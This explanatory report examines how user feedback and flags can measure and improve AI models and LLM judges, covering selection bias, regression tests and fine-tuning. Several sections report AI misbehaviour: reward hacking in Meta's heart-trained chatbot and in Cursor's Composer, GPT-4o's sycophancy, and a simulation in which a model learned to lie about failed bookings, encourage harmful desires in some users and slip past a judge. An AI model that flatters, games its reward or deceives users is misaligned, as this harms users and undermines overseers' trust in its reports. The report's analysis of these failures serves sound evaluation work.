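Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns. The researchers also used a language model to label the tone of the developers' next messages, and this detected positive or negative feeling about 13 times as often as the developers clicked. The model's labels matched human ones in 75% of the cases the researchers checked.

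People give feedback far more often when a researcher has asked them for it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations in a trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis.

| Product | Signal | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Asta research tools | Thumbs | Under 2% of reports |
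| Comments on learners' essays | Like or dislike | About 3% of comments viewed |
| Google's coding assistant | Tone of the next message | About 8% of turns |
| Genetic analysis agent | Feedback that the researchers requested | 86 submissions per 100 conversations |

The last figure is not quite a response rate, because one analysis could take several conversations. The gap is still so large that a team could learn a lot by choosing conversations at random and asking those users directly. Some would ignore the request, but the team would at least know whom it had asked.

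Feedback can lean negative or positive. Written remarks seem to lean negative, with about seven negative turns for each positive one at Google, but the language students liked 92% of the comments they rated.

Even that 92% doesn't show on its own whether satisfied or dissatisfied students were more likely to click. If 98% of the comments satisfied the students who read them, dissatisfied students must have been about four times as likely to click as satisfied ones. If only 85% did, satisfied students must have been about twice as likely to click.

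### Why the thumbs-up share misleads

Suppose a product gives 10,000 responses and 90% of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the team gets 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. The thumbs-up share is 47%, so the product appears to fail more often than it succeeds. More traffic doesn't correct this *selection bias*, because 100,000 responses would give 900 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, which is the same share.

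The size of the error depends on how much likelier dissatisfied users are to click:

satisfied / dissatisfied = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × (click rate if dissatisfied / click rate if satisfied)

Here that is 90/100 × 10, or nine satisfied users for each dissatisfied one. But the team doesn't know that the second ratio is 10. If it guessed 5, it would estimate that 82% of users were satisfied, and if it guessed 20, it would estimate 95%.

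Changes over time can mislead too. If the team makes the thumbs-up button more prominent and 2% of satisfied users now click it, the thumbs-up share rises from 47% to 64% even though the responses haven't improved.

### Correcting for who clicks

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) try to estimate the true share of satisfactory responses. They group conversations by topic, estimate quality within each topic, and weight the topics by their share of all traffic. This corrects for topics that get unusually many feedback clicks. It does not solve the harder problem that, within one topic, unhappy users may click more often than happy ones.

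Each topic has three unknowns, its quality and the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, but the team observes only two numbers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts. In the example above, 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down could come from a product that satisfies 90% of users, with click rates of 1% among satisfied users and 10% among dissatisfied ones. The same counts could come from a product that satisfies 50%, with click rates of 1.8% and 2%. The team can't tell which is true without outside information.

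Morandi and Viswanathan supply that information as *priors*, rough ranges the model starts from. They assume that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, and they allow a wide margin around both figures. They make no such assumption about quality.

To test the method, they used a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored 20,000 answers, and counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory. Their grouping step discarded nearly half the answers for not fitting a topic. A program then simulated users' clicks on the rest, with different click rates for each topic. The table shows how far two estimates were from the true share of satisfactory answers, 62.5%.

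| Most that dissatisfied users could out-click satisfied ones | Error of thumbs-up share | Error with priors on click rates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 times | 18 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 times | 36 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 times | 43 points | 12.9 points |

The abstract gives the error of the thumbs-up share as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. With priors, the models' error stayed between 4 and 13 points, compared with 22 to 33 points without them in the main test, where the limit was 10 times. The priors did harm when both groups clicked equally often, because they made the model correct for a bias that wasn't there.

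The corrected estimate is also imprecise. In the main test, its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, despite about 1,700 clicks from simulated users. An expert who correctly judged 30 random responses would get an interval about as narrow. The simulation also favored the method, because users always clicked honestly, about 17% of responses received a click, and the priors were close to the click rates that the program used. Real products get far fewer clicks, and their owners have to guess or measure those rates.

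The paper opens with a real product whose feedback suggested a quality of 34%, whereas a model's estimate, called the "recovered" figure, was 83%. The example comes from an earlier publication by Morandi and another colleague, whose core method was among those that failed in the new simulation, missing by 26 points. The example shows how large a correction can be, but not that the corrected figure was right.

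A team could instead measure the click rates by having experts judge a random sample of responses, then counting how many of the good and bad ones received a click. But with click rates near 1%, a sample of 500 would contain only a few clicks, and the experts' judgments would already provide a direct estimate of quality. Estimating quality from clicks makes most sense when nobody can read a random sample, for instance because of privacy rules.

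### Failures that users don't report

Besides the selection bias among users who know they are dissatisfied, flags miss errors that users never notice. If the shop's assistant tells a customer that the return period is 14 days when it is 30, she may keep headphones she doesn't want and thank the assistant for its help.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count failures like this in 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the problem was plainly visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed. The most common type was the *walkaway*, where the user leaves abruptly. Other common types included the *confidence trap*, where the user accepts a confident wrong answer, and the *silent mismatch*, where a plausible answer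 serves a different goal from the user's.

The 79% figure is less reliable than the study's size suggests. Most conversations had only one message from the user, so the user had no chance to complain in the chat, and a person who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Language models also assigned all the final labels. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84) when both worked from the same short summary of warning signs, but less closely (0.62) when they read the conversations themselves.

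Potts and Sudhof also generated new answers to 2,000 of the old requests with four newer models. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that means little because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object to them.

Experienced users are more likely to speak up. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a later analysis of about 21,000 WildChat conversations, found that 86% of failures were invisible among the users least skilled with AI, compared with 22% among the most skilled. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since the model that rated users' skill counted questioning answers and asking for changes as signs of skill. But skilled users also attempted harder tasks, so a team that works only from complaints may spend its time on their difficult requests while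 beginners accept wrong answers to easy ones.

### When users prefer the worse answer

A user may also like an answer for the very thing that makes it bad, such as flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or disagreed. In the third, 800 people talked with either a flattering or a critical chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

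People rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more willing to use the same source again. They also became more convinced that they were right, and their willingness to apologise or make amends was 10% to 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

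The experiments used a survey scale, and a thumbs button might produce a different pattern. They also had no neutral reply, so some of the gap may come from people rating criticism lower rather than rating flattery higher. The effect is the same for a team that counts thumbs, because the reply that takes the user's side scores better either way.

Users' ratings of Anthropic's Claude suggest the same thing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values, for example when Claude wrote every message they sent to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare, but conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Some users later said they regretted sending messages Claude had written. People usually rate a response when they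 receive it, before they can know how it will turn out. Users also chose whether to rate Claude, so the difference may not hold for everyone.

The partner who received those messages could not flag the failure, and neither could the person who was owed an apology. The same is true of a shop that loses money on a refund it didn't owe, or a restaurant that gets a fake bad review written by a chatbot. Flags are therefore weakest at catching failures that benefit the user and harm someone else. Spot checks are better at finding these cases, provided the rubric covers the interests of people outside the conversation.

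### Mistaken and malicious flags

Some users mark down good responses. *WildReward* notes that people complain when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, and Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for doing something it should have refused.

An honest flag can also reflect only personal taste. One customer dislikes a reply because it is too long, and another wants more detail in a different reply. Neither reply fails the shop's rubric, and changing the assistant to suit the first customer would annoy the second. If hundreds of customers find the replies too long, the team has learned something about its product, but it should count those complaints separately from false statements and broken returns.

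Like the judge's false alarms, mistaken flags add up when most responses are good. Suppose that in the running example customers flag 10% of the 200 bad responses and, by mistake or as a matter of taste, 0.2% of the 9,800 good ones. The team then receives about 20 correct flags and 20 wrong ones.

Those flags are still worth reading, especially where they contradict the judge. The judge passed 9,330 responses, 20 of them bad. At the same rates, users would flag two of the bad responses and about 19 of the good ones. A reviewer who reads these 21 flagged responses would find that about one in ten is bad, compared with one in 470 when reading passed responses at random, but would not see the other 18 bad responses. The gain depends on users noticing the bad responses the judge passed as often as they notice other failures, which they won't when an error sounds convincing to both them and the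 judge.

Deliberate abuse is easy when so few people click. In the earlier example with 190 clicks, a script that added 100 thumbs-up would raise the product's score from 47% to 66%. A competitor could add thumbs-down to lower the score, and a customer might report a correct refusal in the hope of getting a refund. Morandi and Viswanathan leave coordinated abuse as an open problem. Limiting each account to one flag per response would stop the crudest attempts. It also makes sense to have a reviewer confirm a flag before anyone changes the product in response.

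### What a flag count can measure

The number of flags that reviewers confirm is a minimum count of bad responses. If they confirm 20 this week, there were at least 20 bad responses, and there may have been 200. A week without flags doesn't show that the product worked.

A sudden rise in flags is a useful warning sign if the form and the mix of users have stayed the same. A product that normally gets 100 thumbs-down a week will vary by about 20 either way by chance, so 200 deserves attention, while 115 is within the normal range. The count for one topic can be more useful than the total. If complaints about refunds go from five to 25 on the day the policy changes, the team knows to investigate that change.

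Flag counts are a poor way to compare this year's assistant with last year's, because the users and their expectations will have changed too. It is fairer to give each version to a random half of current users, with the same flag buttons. Even then, a more flattering version might get fewer flags despite making more mistakes.

### What to ask on the form

A good form helps a reviewer check the complaint without guessing what the user meant. The software can supply most of the technical details, so the user only has to add what the company can't see.

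| Field | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Conversation, product version and action log, attached automatically with the user's consent | The reviewer can see exactly what happened |
| "What were you trying to do?" | Reveals answers to the wrong question |
| Type of problem, such as a false statement, an action that didn't happen, a refusal, or tone and length | Separates errors from taste |
| "What should it have said or done?" | Gives the team a correction to check |
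| "How did you find out?" | Provides evidence, such as a label that never arrived |
| "Did this cost you money or cause harm?" | Shows which reports are urgent |

Every extra question will probably put some people off reporting, so the form should accept a report with only the type of problem filled in. It should also have an "other" box, since a fixed list covers only failures the team has already thought of.

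Even a good flagging form covers only one response at a time, so a customer who objects to dealing with a chatbot at all has nowhere to say so. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that companies should discuss with the public what language models are for, not just adjust answers to suit users' preferences.

The timing of a feedback request matters as much as its questions. A customer who clicks a thumbs button under the reply gives an opinion before she knows whether the return went through. The shop could email her a link to the form a week later, when she knows whether the label has come.

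## When do flagged responses improve the generator, and when do they make it worse?

A customer's report that no label came is useful only if somebody acts on it. The simplest response is to repair whatever caused the failure, such as a prompt, a document search or a piece of software. The team can also add the case to the tests that each new version has to pass. It can fine-tune the generator, which means training it further on corrected answers, or use user feedback as a reward to train it to earn more praise and fewer complaints. Repairs and tests take little effort and are easier to undo than training. Training on raw flags also means that no reviewer has removed the mistaken ones.

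### Repairing the cause

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether she can return headphones that arrived three weeks ago. The assistant replies that the return period is 14 days, so she is too late. She clicks thumbs-down and writes, "Your website says 30 days." A reviewer checks the policy and confirms that she is right.

The reviewer then has to find out where the 14 came from. Like many support assistants, this one searches the company's documents and adds the best matches to the prompt, a step called *retrieval*. The reviewer sees in the log that the search returned an old policy page from before the shop extended the limit, and the generator repeated the old number. Deleting the page from the search index fixes this reply and any others that would have relied on the page. The shop should also look for other customers who got the wrong answer, since most of them won't have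 complained.

The same thumbs-down could have had a different cause. If the current policy was in the prompt and the generator misread it, the team could reword the policy or add an instruction. If the reply was right but the return request failed, an engineer has to fix the software. A count of thumbs-downs doesn't show which of these happened, so somebody has to read the log.

Anthropic had to do this on a large scale in April 2026, after some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three separate changes affecting its coding agent, Claude Code, and two related products. Customers who used the models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. According to LeadDev, one of the changes was an instruction that limited the agent's responses between actions to 25 words. It measurably reduced coding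 quality, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

The users correctly reported a problem, but retraining the model on their complaints would have left the faulty instruction in place. The case also shows that a one-line prompt edit can do real damage, so fixes to a prompt should be tested too.

### Turning the flag into a test

A *regression test* checks that a new version of a product still handles a case that an earlier version handled correctly. For the headphones, the test would store the customer's question and the delivery date. The assistant would pass if it accepted the return and didn't mention a 14-day limit. The test should run the real document search as well as the generator, because the fault was in the search.

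Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tests drawn from real failures, prioritizing the failures that affect users most. Two experts should be able to grade each test independently and reach the same verdict. By that standard, a complaint that a reply was too long makes a poor test unless the team has decided how long a reply should be.

A single test can lead the shop to overcorrect the assistant. If the shop tests only a return that the assistant should accept, an assistant that accepts every return will pass. The shop therefore also needs a case that the assistant should refuse, such as a return of headphones delivered six weeks ago. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested web search in Claude, and needed both questions that require a search, such as today's weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

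One successful run isn't enough either, because a generator can answer the same question differently each time. If it gets the headphone case right 75% of the time, it will pass three runs in a row 42% of the time and ten in a row only 6% of the time.

Anthropic says a regression suite should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop is a sign that something has broken. Because its cases are hand-picked, the suite can't measure overall quality. The team can also make a test pass without fixing the problem, for instance by adding a line about headphones to the prompt. It helps to write several variants of each test, such as one about a kettle that arrived 20 days ago, and hide some from the people who edit the prompt.

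### Fine-tuning on a corrected answer

To use the same flag for fine-tuning, an expert writes the reply the customer should have received: "Yes. You have 30 days from delivery, so there is still time to return them." The training example pairs this reply with the generator's logged prompt, but that prompt contains the old policy page, so training on the pair would teach the generator to contradict its own documents. If the team replaces the page with the current one, the generator will probably answer correctly without training.

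Fine-tuning could also cause errors if the shop later extends the return period to 45 days, because a generator trained on hundreds of replies that mention 30 may keep giving the old figure. For this flag, the team should stop after the repair and the test. Fine-tuning makes more sense when many confirmed flags share a fault that persists despite clear instructions and the right documents, or when a company wants a small, cheap model for one narrow job.

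NVIDIA had both aims with NVInfo, an assistant that answers its employees' questions. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used three months of feedback to improve the assistant. A *data flywheel* is a loop in which use of a product provides data for improving it. NVInfo's router, a language model, first sends each question to one of seven specialised sections, such as public holidays or company policies. Another step rephrases the question for the document search.

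Employees gave NVInfo 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down. The team traced 26 of the thumbs-down to the router and estimated that about 16 came from the rephrasing step. When someone asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, the router chose the section on public holidays instead of the one on policies, and NVInfo replied that it didn't have enough information. In another case, the rephrasing step changed "RESS", which stands for Real Estate & Site Services, to "Resource". The team labeled the remaining 453 complaints, or 91.5% of the total, "other", so the repairs to the router and the rephrasing step addressed fewer than one complaint in ten.

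An LLM judge helped find the routing errors, but only 32 of the 140 it reported were real, a precision of 23%. The paper says the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, which happens to be the share of its reports that were wrong. If the team had trained on all 140 without checking them, most of the corrections would have been mistakes.

The company then fine-tuned a much smaller model to replace the router.

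| Router | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (original) | 96% | 0.26 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 14% | 0.08 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-tuned | 86% | 0.08 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 seconds |

The new router is faster and cheaper to run, which is a substantial gain, but it is no more accurate. The training and test data consisted of 729 original examples, the same as the number of thumbs-up, and the 32 corrected errors. A router that got every original example right and every corrected one wrong would score about 96% on this data. The fine-tuned router now handles the question about vacation days correctly, but its score doesn't show that routing errors became less common overall.

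For the rephrasing step, the team read 250 of the thumbs-down responses, found ten errors and chose four for a larger model to imitate. The model wrote 5,000 similar examples. On the 500 examples set aside for testing, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, a gain of about 18 answers. Those 500 also imitated the same four complaints, so the gain on employees' real questions could be smaller. A list of company abbreviations in the prompt might have fixed the "RESS" error with less work.

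Feedback from trained staff is easier to use. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb in which customer support workers choose between pairs of replies, record whether they used a suggestion and why, mark which documents were relevant and report missing information. Airbnb uses all of this to update the system. In a US pilot, retrieval found 11.7% more of the relevant documents, the helpfulness of replies rose by 8.4% and workers' use of the suggestions by 4.5%. Updates that used to take months now take weeks. These workers know the policies and can say which part of the system failed, whereas NVIDIA's team had to work that out from the logs.

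### Learning from complaints in conversation

A larger company might hope to learn directly from what users write, without experts. Liu and colleagues tested this with conversations where a model had detected user dissatisfaction. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the disappointing answers, with either the user's complaint in the prompt or only the original question. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 rewritten answers in each run. For comparison, they did the same with answers from random conversations.

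Another method, KTO, used no rewritten answers. It trains a model to make responses that users liked more likely and responses they disliked less likely. The researchers graded all the models on MT-Bench, the questions from Zheng and colleagues' study, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. These are the results for conversations from WildChat, with higher scores being better:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
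|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on likes and dislikes | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Rewritten answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Rewritten answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it did worse than rewriting random answers and left Vicuna below its starting score. Most of Mistral's improvement must have come from imitating GPT-4o-mini, since random conversations also helped it. With conversations from a second collection, using the complaints beat using random conversations for only one of the two models on MT-Bench and for neither on WildBench.

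Liu and colleagues suggest that users state explicitly what they want in WildBench questions, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows their instructions less closely. A customer who asks for a one-sentence answer doesn't want the return address, opening hours and a warranty link, even if earlier customers complained that these were missing.

Noise probably contributed as well. In a test on conversations that people had labelled in full, the detector found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Better detection might improve the results. The models are old and small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a leading model could learn from the same complaints.

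### Rewarding approval

A thumbs-up or a heart contains no corrected answer, but a developer can still train on it, usually by building a *reward model* that predicts how likely users are to approve of a response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator so that its responses get higher predictions. Nobody has to read the responses, which makes the method attractive for a product with millions of users. But the generator learns whatever tends to go with approval, including traits that don't make a response better.

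Meta tried this with "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of its chatbot can add to a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The researchers then trained three versions of a generator with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the new reward zero, moderate or high weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

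| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of responses, so the 28% increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The version that achieved this increase lost the most helpfulness, and both versions trained on hearts did worse on safety, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained.

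The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The trained versions began to end conversations early and asked about half as many follow-up questions. One reply to a greeting began "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." With the high weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn. The reward model was also poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it tended to mark down correct refusals.

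Meta had similar trouble with the characters that people can chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind them and explain why reward models trained on thumbs can go wrong:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model prefers long answers to useful questions.
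- They often give it at the end of a conversation, when flattery and thanks are common.
- The share of thumbs-up differs between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so the reward model can score the type of conversation instead of the response.
- A user who enjoyed the earlier messages may approve of a poor last one.

Version 12 was the project's clearest failure. The reward model rated its responses better than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long live test, the share of days on which people used the product barely changed, and the amount of use among those who used it fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards responses for which the reward model's predictions were unreliable.

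It's unclear how far thumbs were to blame. The main reward throughout the project came from trained annotators' preferences, with smaller contributions from models that predicted users' behaviour. The paper never lists the signals used for version 12, but it cites that version's failure as a reason for no longer using the behaviour models directly as rewards, which suggests that version 12 used them. Later versions used predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help select training examples. The team also began to treat any win rate above 65% as a warning. Both changes seem sensible, although more use of a companion chatbot doesn't necessarily mean its responses are better for users.

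Training on users' behaviour can work better when that behaviour depends on how good the response was. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor retrains its model, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A programmer may still keep an edit that contains a bug, but has more reason to check the edit than a user has to check a friendly message before giving it a heart.

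Composer's training also produced reward hacking. At first the team discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. They also test each new version before release. The modest gains therefore depend on people who watch for odd behaviour and can correct the training quickly.

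### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a generator getting worse partly because of user approval is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

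The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the company ran its usual offline tests, which use stored questions instead of live users, and the results were generally good. It also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update.

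OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in spot checks it calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI released the update even though a few testers were uneasy, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well.

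The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A first, shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, published on May 2, OpenAI promised to:

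- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good;
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision;
- add tests for sycophancy, and improve its offline and A/B tests more generally;
- consider an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback;
- announce even small updates, and explain their known limitations.

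The testers who spot-checked the update were right to have doubts, and OpenAI overruled them. But they hadn't identified the fault, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers doubt updates that turn out to be fine. A company that blocked every release on a vague feeling might release very little. OpenAI would have done better to ask the testers for the replies that bothered them and have other staff compare these with the old version's replies, without knowing which was which. A few days of this might have revealed the flattery.

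User approval was also part of the cause, because OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to the training reward and then judged the A/B test partly by those ratings. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test even if its answers are no better, particularly since Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report a test of the update without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the harm that reward caused. Users' feedback also helped reveal the problem over the weekend.

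### Learning which users to mislead

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that training on user approval could have much worse effects. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The shop's message about a return that never went through would earn a thumbs-up for the same reason.

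In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else properly. A small random spot check could miss all of these users.

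The researchers tried to prevent this by having an LLM judge remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harmful behaviour. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to catch. Adding standard safety examples to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Those tests often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original one.

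Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward it. The models are also old, though larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The experiment remains useful because it shows that a model can treat a small group of users badly without much effect on average scores.

### The conditions under which flags help

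Flags are most likely to help when somebody confirms the failure and finds its cause before changing anything. Anthropic did this with the complaints about Claude Code, and NVIDIA did it for about 40 of its 495 flags. Training directly on heart or thumb reactions skips this step, so the model also learns from mistaken flags, flattery and the selection bias in who clicks.

A company that trains on users' reactions should prefer reactions that depend on whether the response worked. Cursor's kept edits meet this condition much better than Meta's hearts. However, reward hacking occurred in both cases, so a good signal isn't enough to prevent it.

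The company also needs a check that doesn't depend on the same approval, and someone with the authority to stop a release that fails it. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the helpfulness score was such a check. It revealed the drawback of the higher weight and led the researchers to favour the moderate one. For version 12, the low score on internal conversations was a sign that the high score on user traffic couldn't be trusted. OpenAI had an independent check in its expert testers but gave more weight to users' approval. NVIDIA's tests were less independent than they looked, because they came largely from the same feedback as the training data.

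Few companies have enough feedback to face the choice that Meta and OpenAI did. If the shop's reviewers confirm 20 flags a week, they will need about 96 years to match the 100,000 hearts Meta used. But the first week's 20 flags are enough to start a useful regression suite.

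## How do human corrections improve the judge?

The judge has already graded every response that a person reviews, so each review also tests the judge. When a reviewer fails a response that the judge passed, the judge may be wrong, but the reviewer may be wrong instead, or the rubric may not settle the question. As with a bad response, the team needs to find the cause before it adds the response to the judge's prompt as a correction or changes anything else.

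### What a disagreement can mean

| Cause | Example from the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is wrong | It passes a reply that gives the return period as 14 days | Clarify the rubric, add the reply as an example or try another model |
| The reviewer is wrong | She misreads the delivery date and fails a reply that correctly accepts a return | Correct the label and leave the judge alone |
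| The rubric is unclear | A reply offers store credit after six weeks, and the rubric mentions only refunds | An expert decides whether credit counts, and the team rewrites the rule |
| The failure is new | A reply states the policy correctly but includes another customer's address | Add a criterion, or a program that checks for personal data |

The two verdicts don't show which row applies, so someone has to reread the response, preferably without knowing which verdict came from the judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, one researcher did this for 163 benchmark items on which GPT-6 or the decision model Jev had contradicted the benchmark's label. Both models had contradicted the label on 26 answers from HaluEval, which tests whether answers match the evidence supplied, and in 24 of those cases the evidence didn't support the label. On the harder JudgeBench, most of the models' apparent mistakes were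 real. The two models gave different verdicts on 69 items, and the researcher sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

A label can also be correct but too narrow. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered a fact in some source passages, had models answer questions from the altered passages, and had judges check the answers against the originals. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted error. One person reviewed 25 of the judges' apparent false alarms and found that 22 were other real errors, such as crediting an accounting rule to the wrong body. Two more came from wrong labels, and one was unclear. The cases had a single reviewer and weren't a random sample, so they don't give a general rate. Still, a team that corrected the judge to match the labels in all 25 cases would have taught it to ignore real errors.

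Reviewers' mistakes distort the judge's measured catch rate most when failures are rare. In the running example, a reviewer who gets 5% of her verdicts wrong fails 680 responses, of which only 190 are bad. If her mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the judge will have flagged about 196 of those 680, so its catch rate appears to be 29% instead of 90%, and most of its supposed misses are good responses. On a test set that is half failures, the same reviewer would put the catch rate at about 86%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates measured against fallible labels show how often the judge agrees with the annotator, not how often it is right. It gives a correction for when the annotator's error rates are known, but having a second person check each supposed miss is simpler and also produces clean examples.

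After removing the reviewers' mistakes, the team can look for a pattern in the judge's errors. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how chatbots use what they remember about people, a linguist sorted the errors of two judges, POLLUX and DeepSeek-R1. Among the errors that affected a right-or-wrong verdict, POLLUX was too harsh in 37 of 58, and DeepSeek-R1 was too lenient in 36 of 47. A stricter rubric might help DeepSeek-R1 but would make POLLUX worse.

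### Changing the rubric, the examples or the model

Rewriting the rubric is a good way to resolve disagreements about what a rule means. Before the main grading for *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about scientific computing, an annotator scored five trial cases that the researchers had already scored. Where the scores differed, the researchers reworded the rubric and kept their own scores. This makes sense if they were sure what they had meant by the rubric, but otherwise their scores need rechecking too.

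A person has to decide what the rule should mean. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges graded responses, and a language model, instead of a person, rewrote the rubric clauses on which they disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. In the store-credit case, a clearer rule would get every judge to give the same verdict, but that verdict could be the opposite of what the shop wants.

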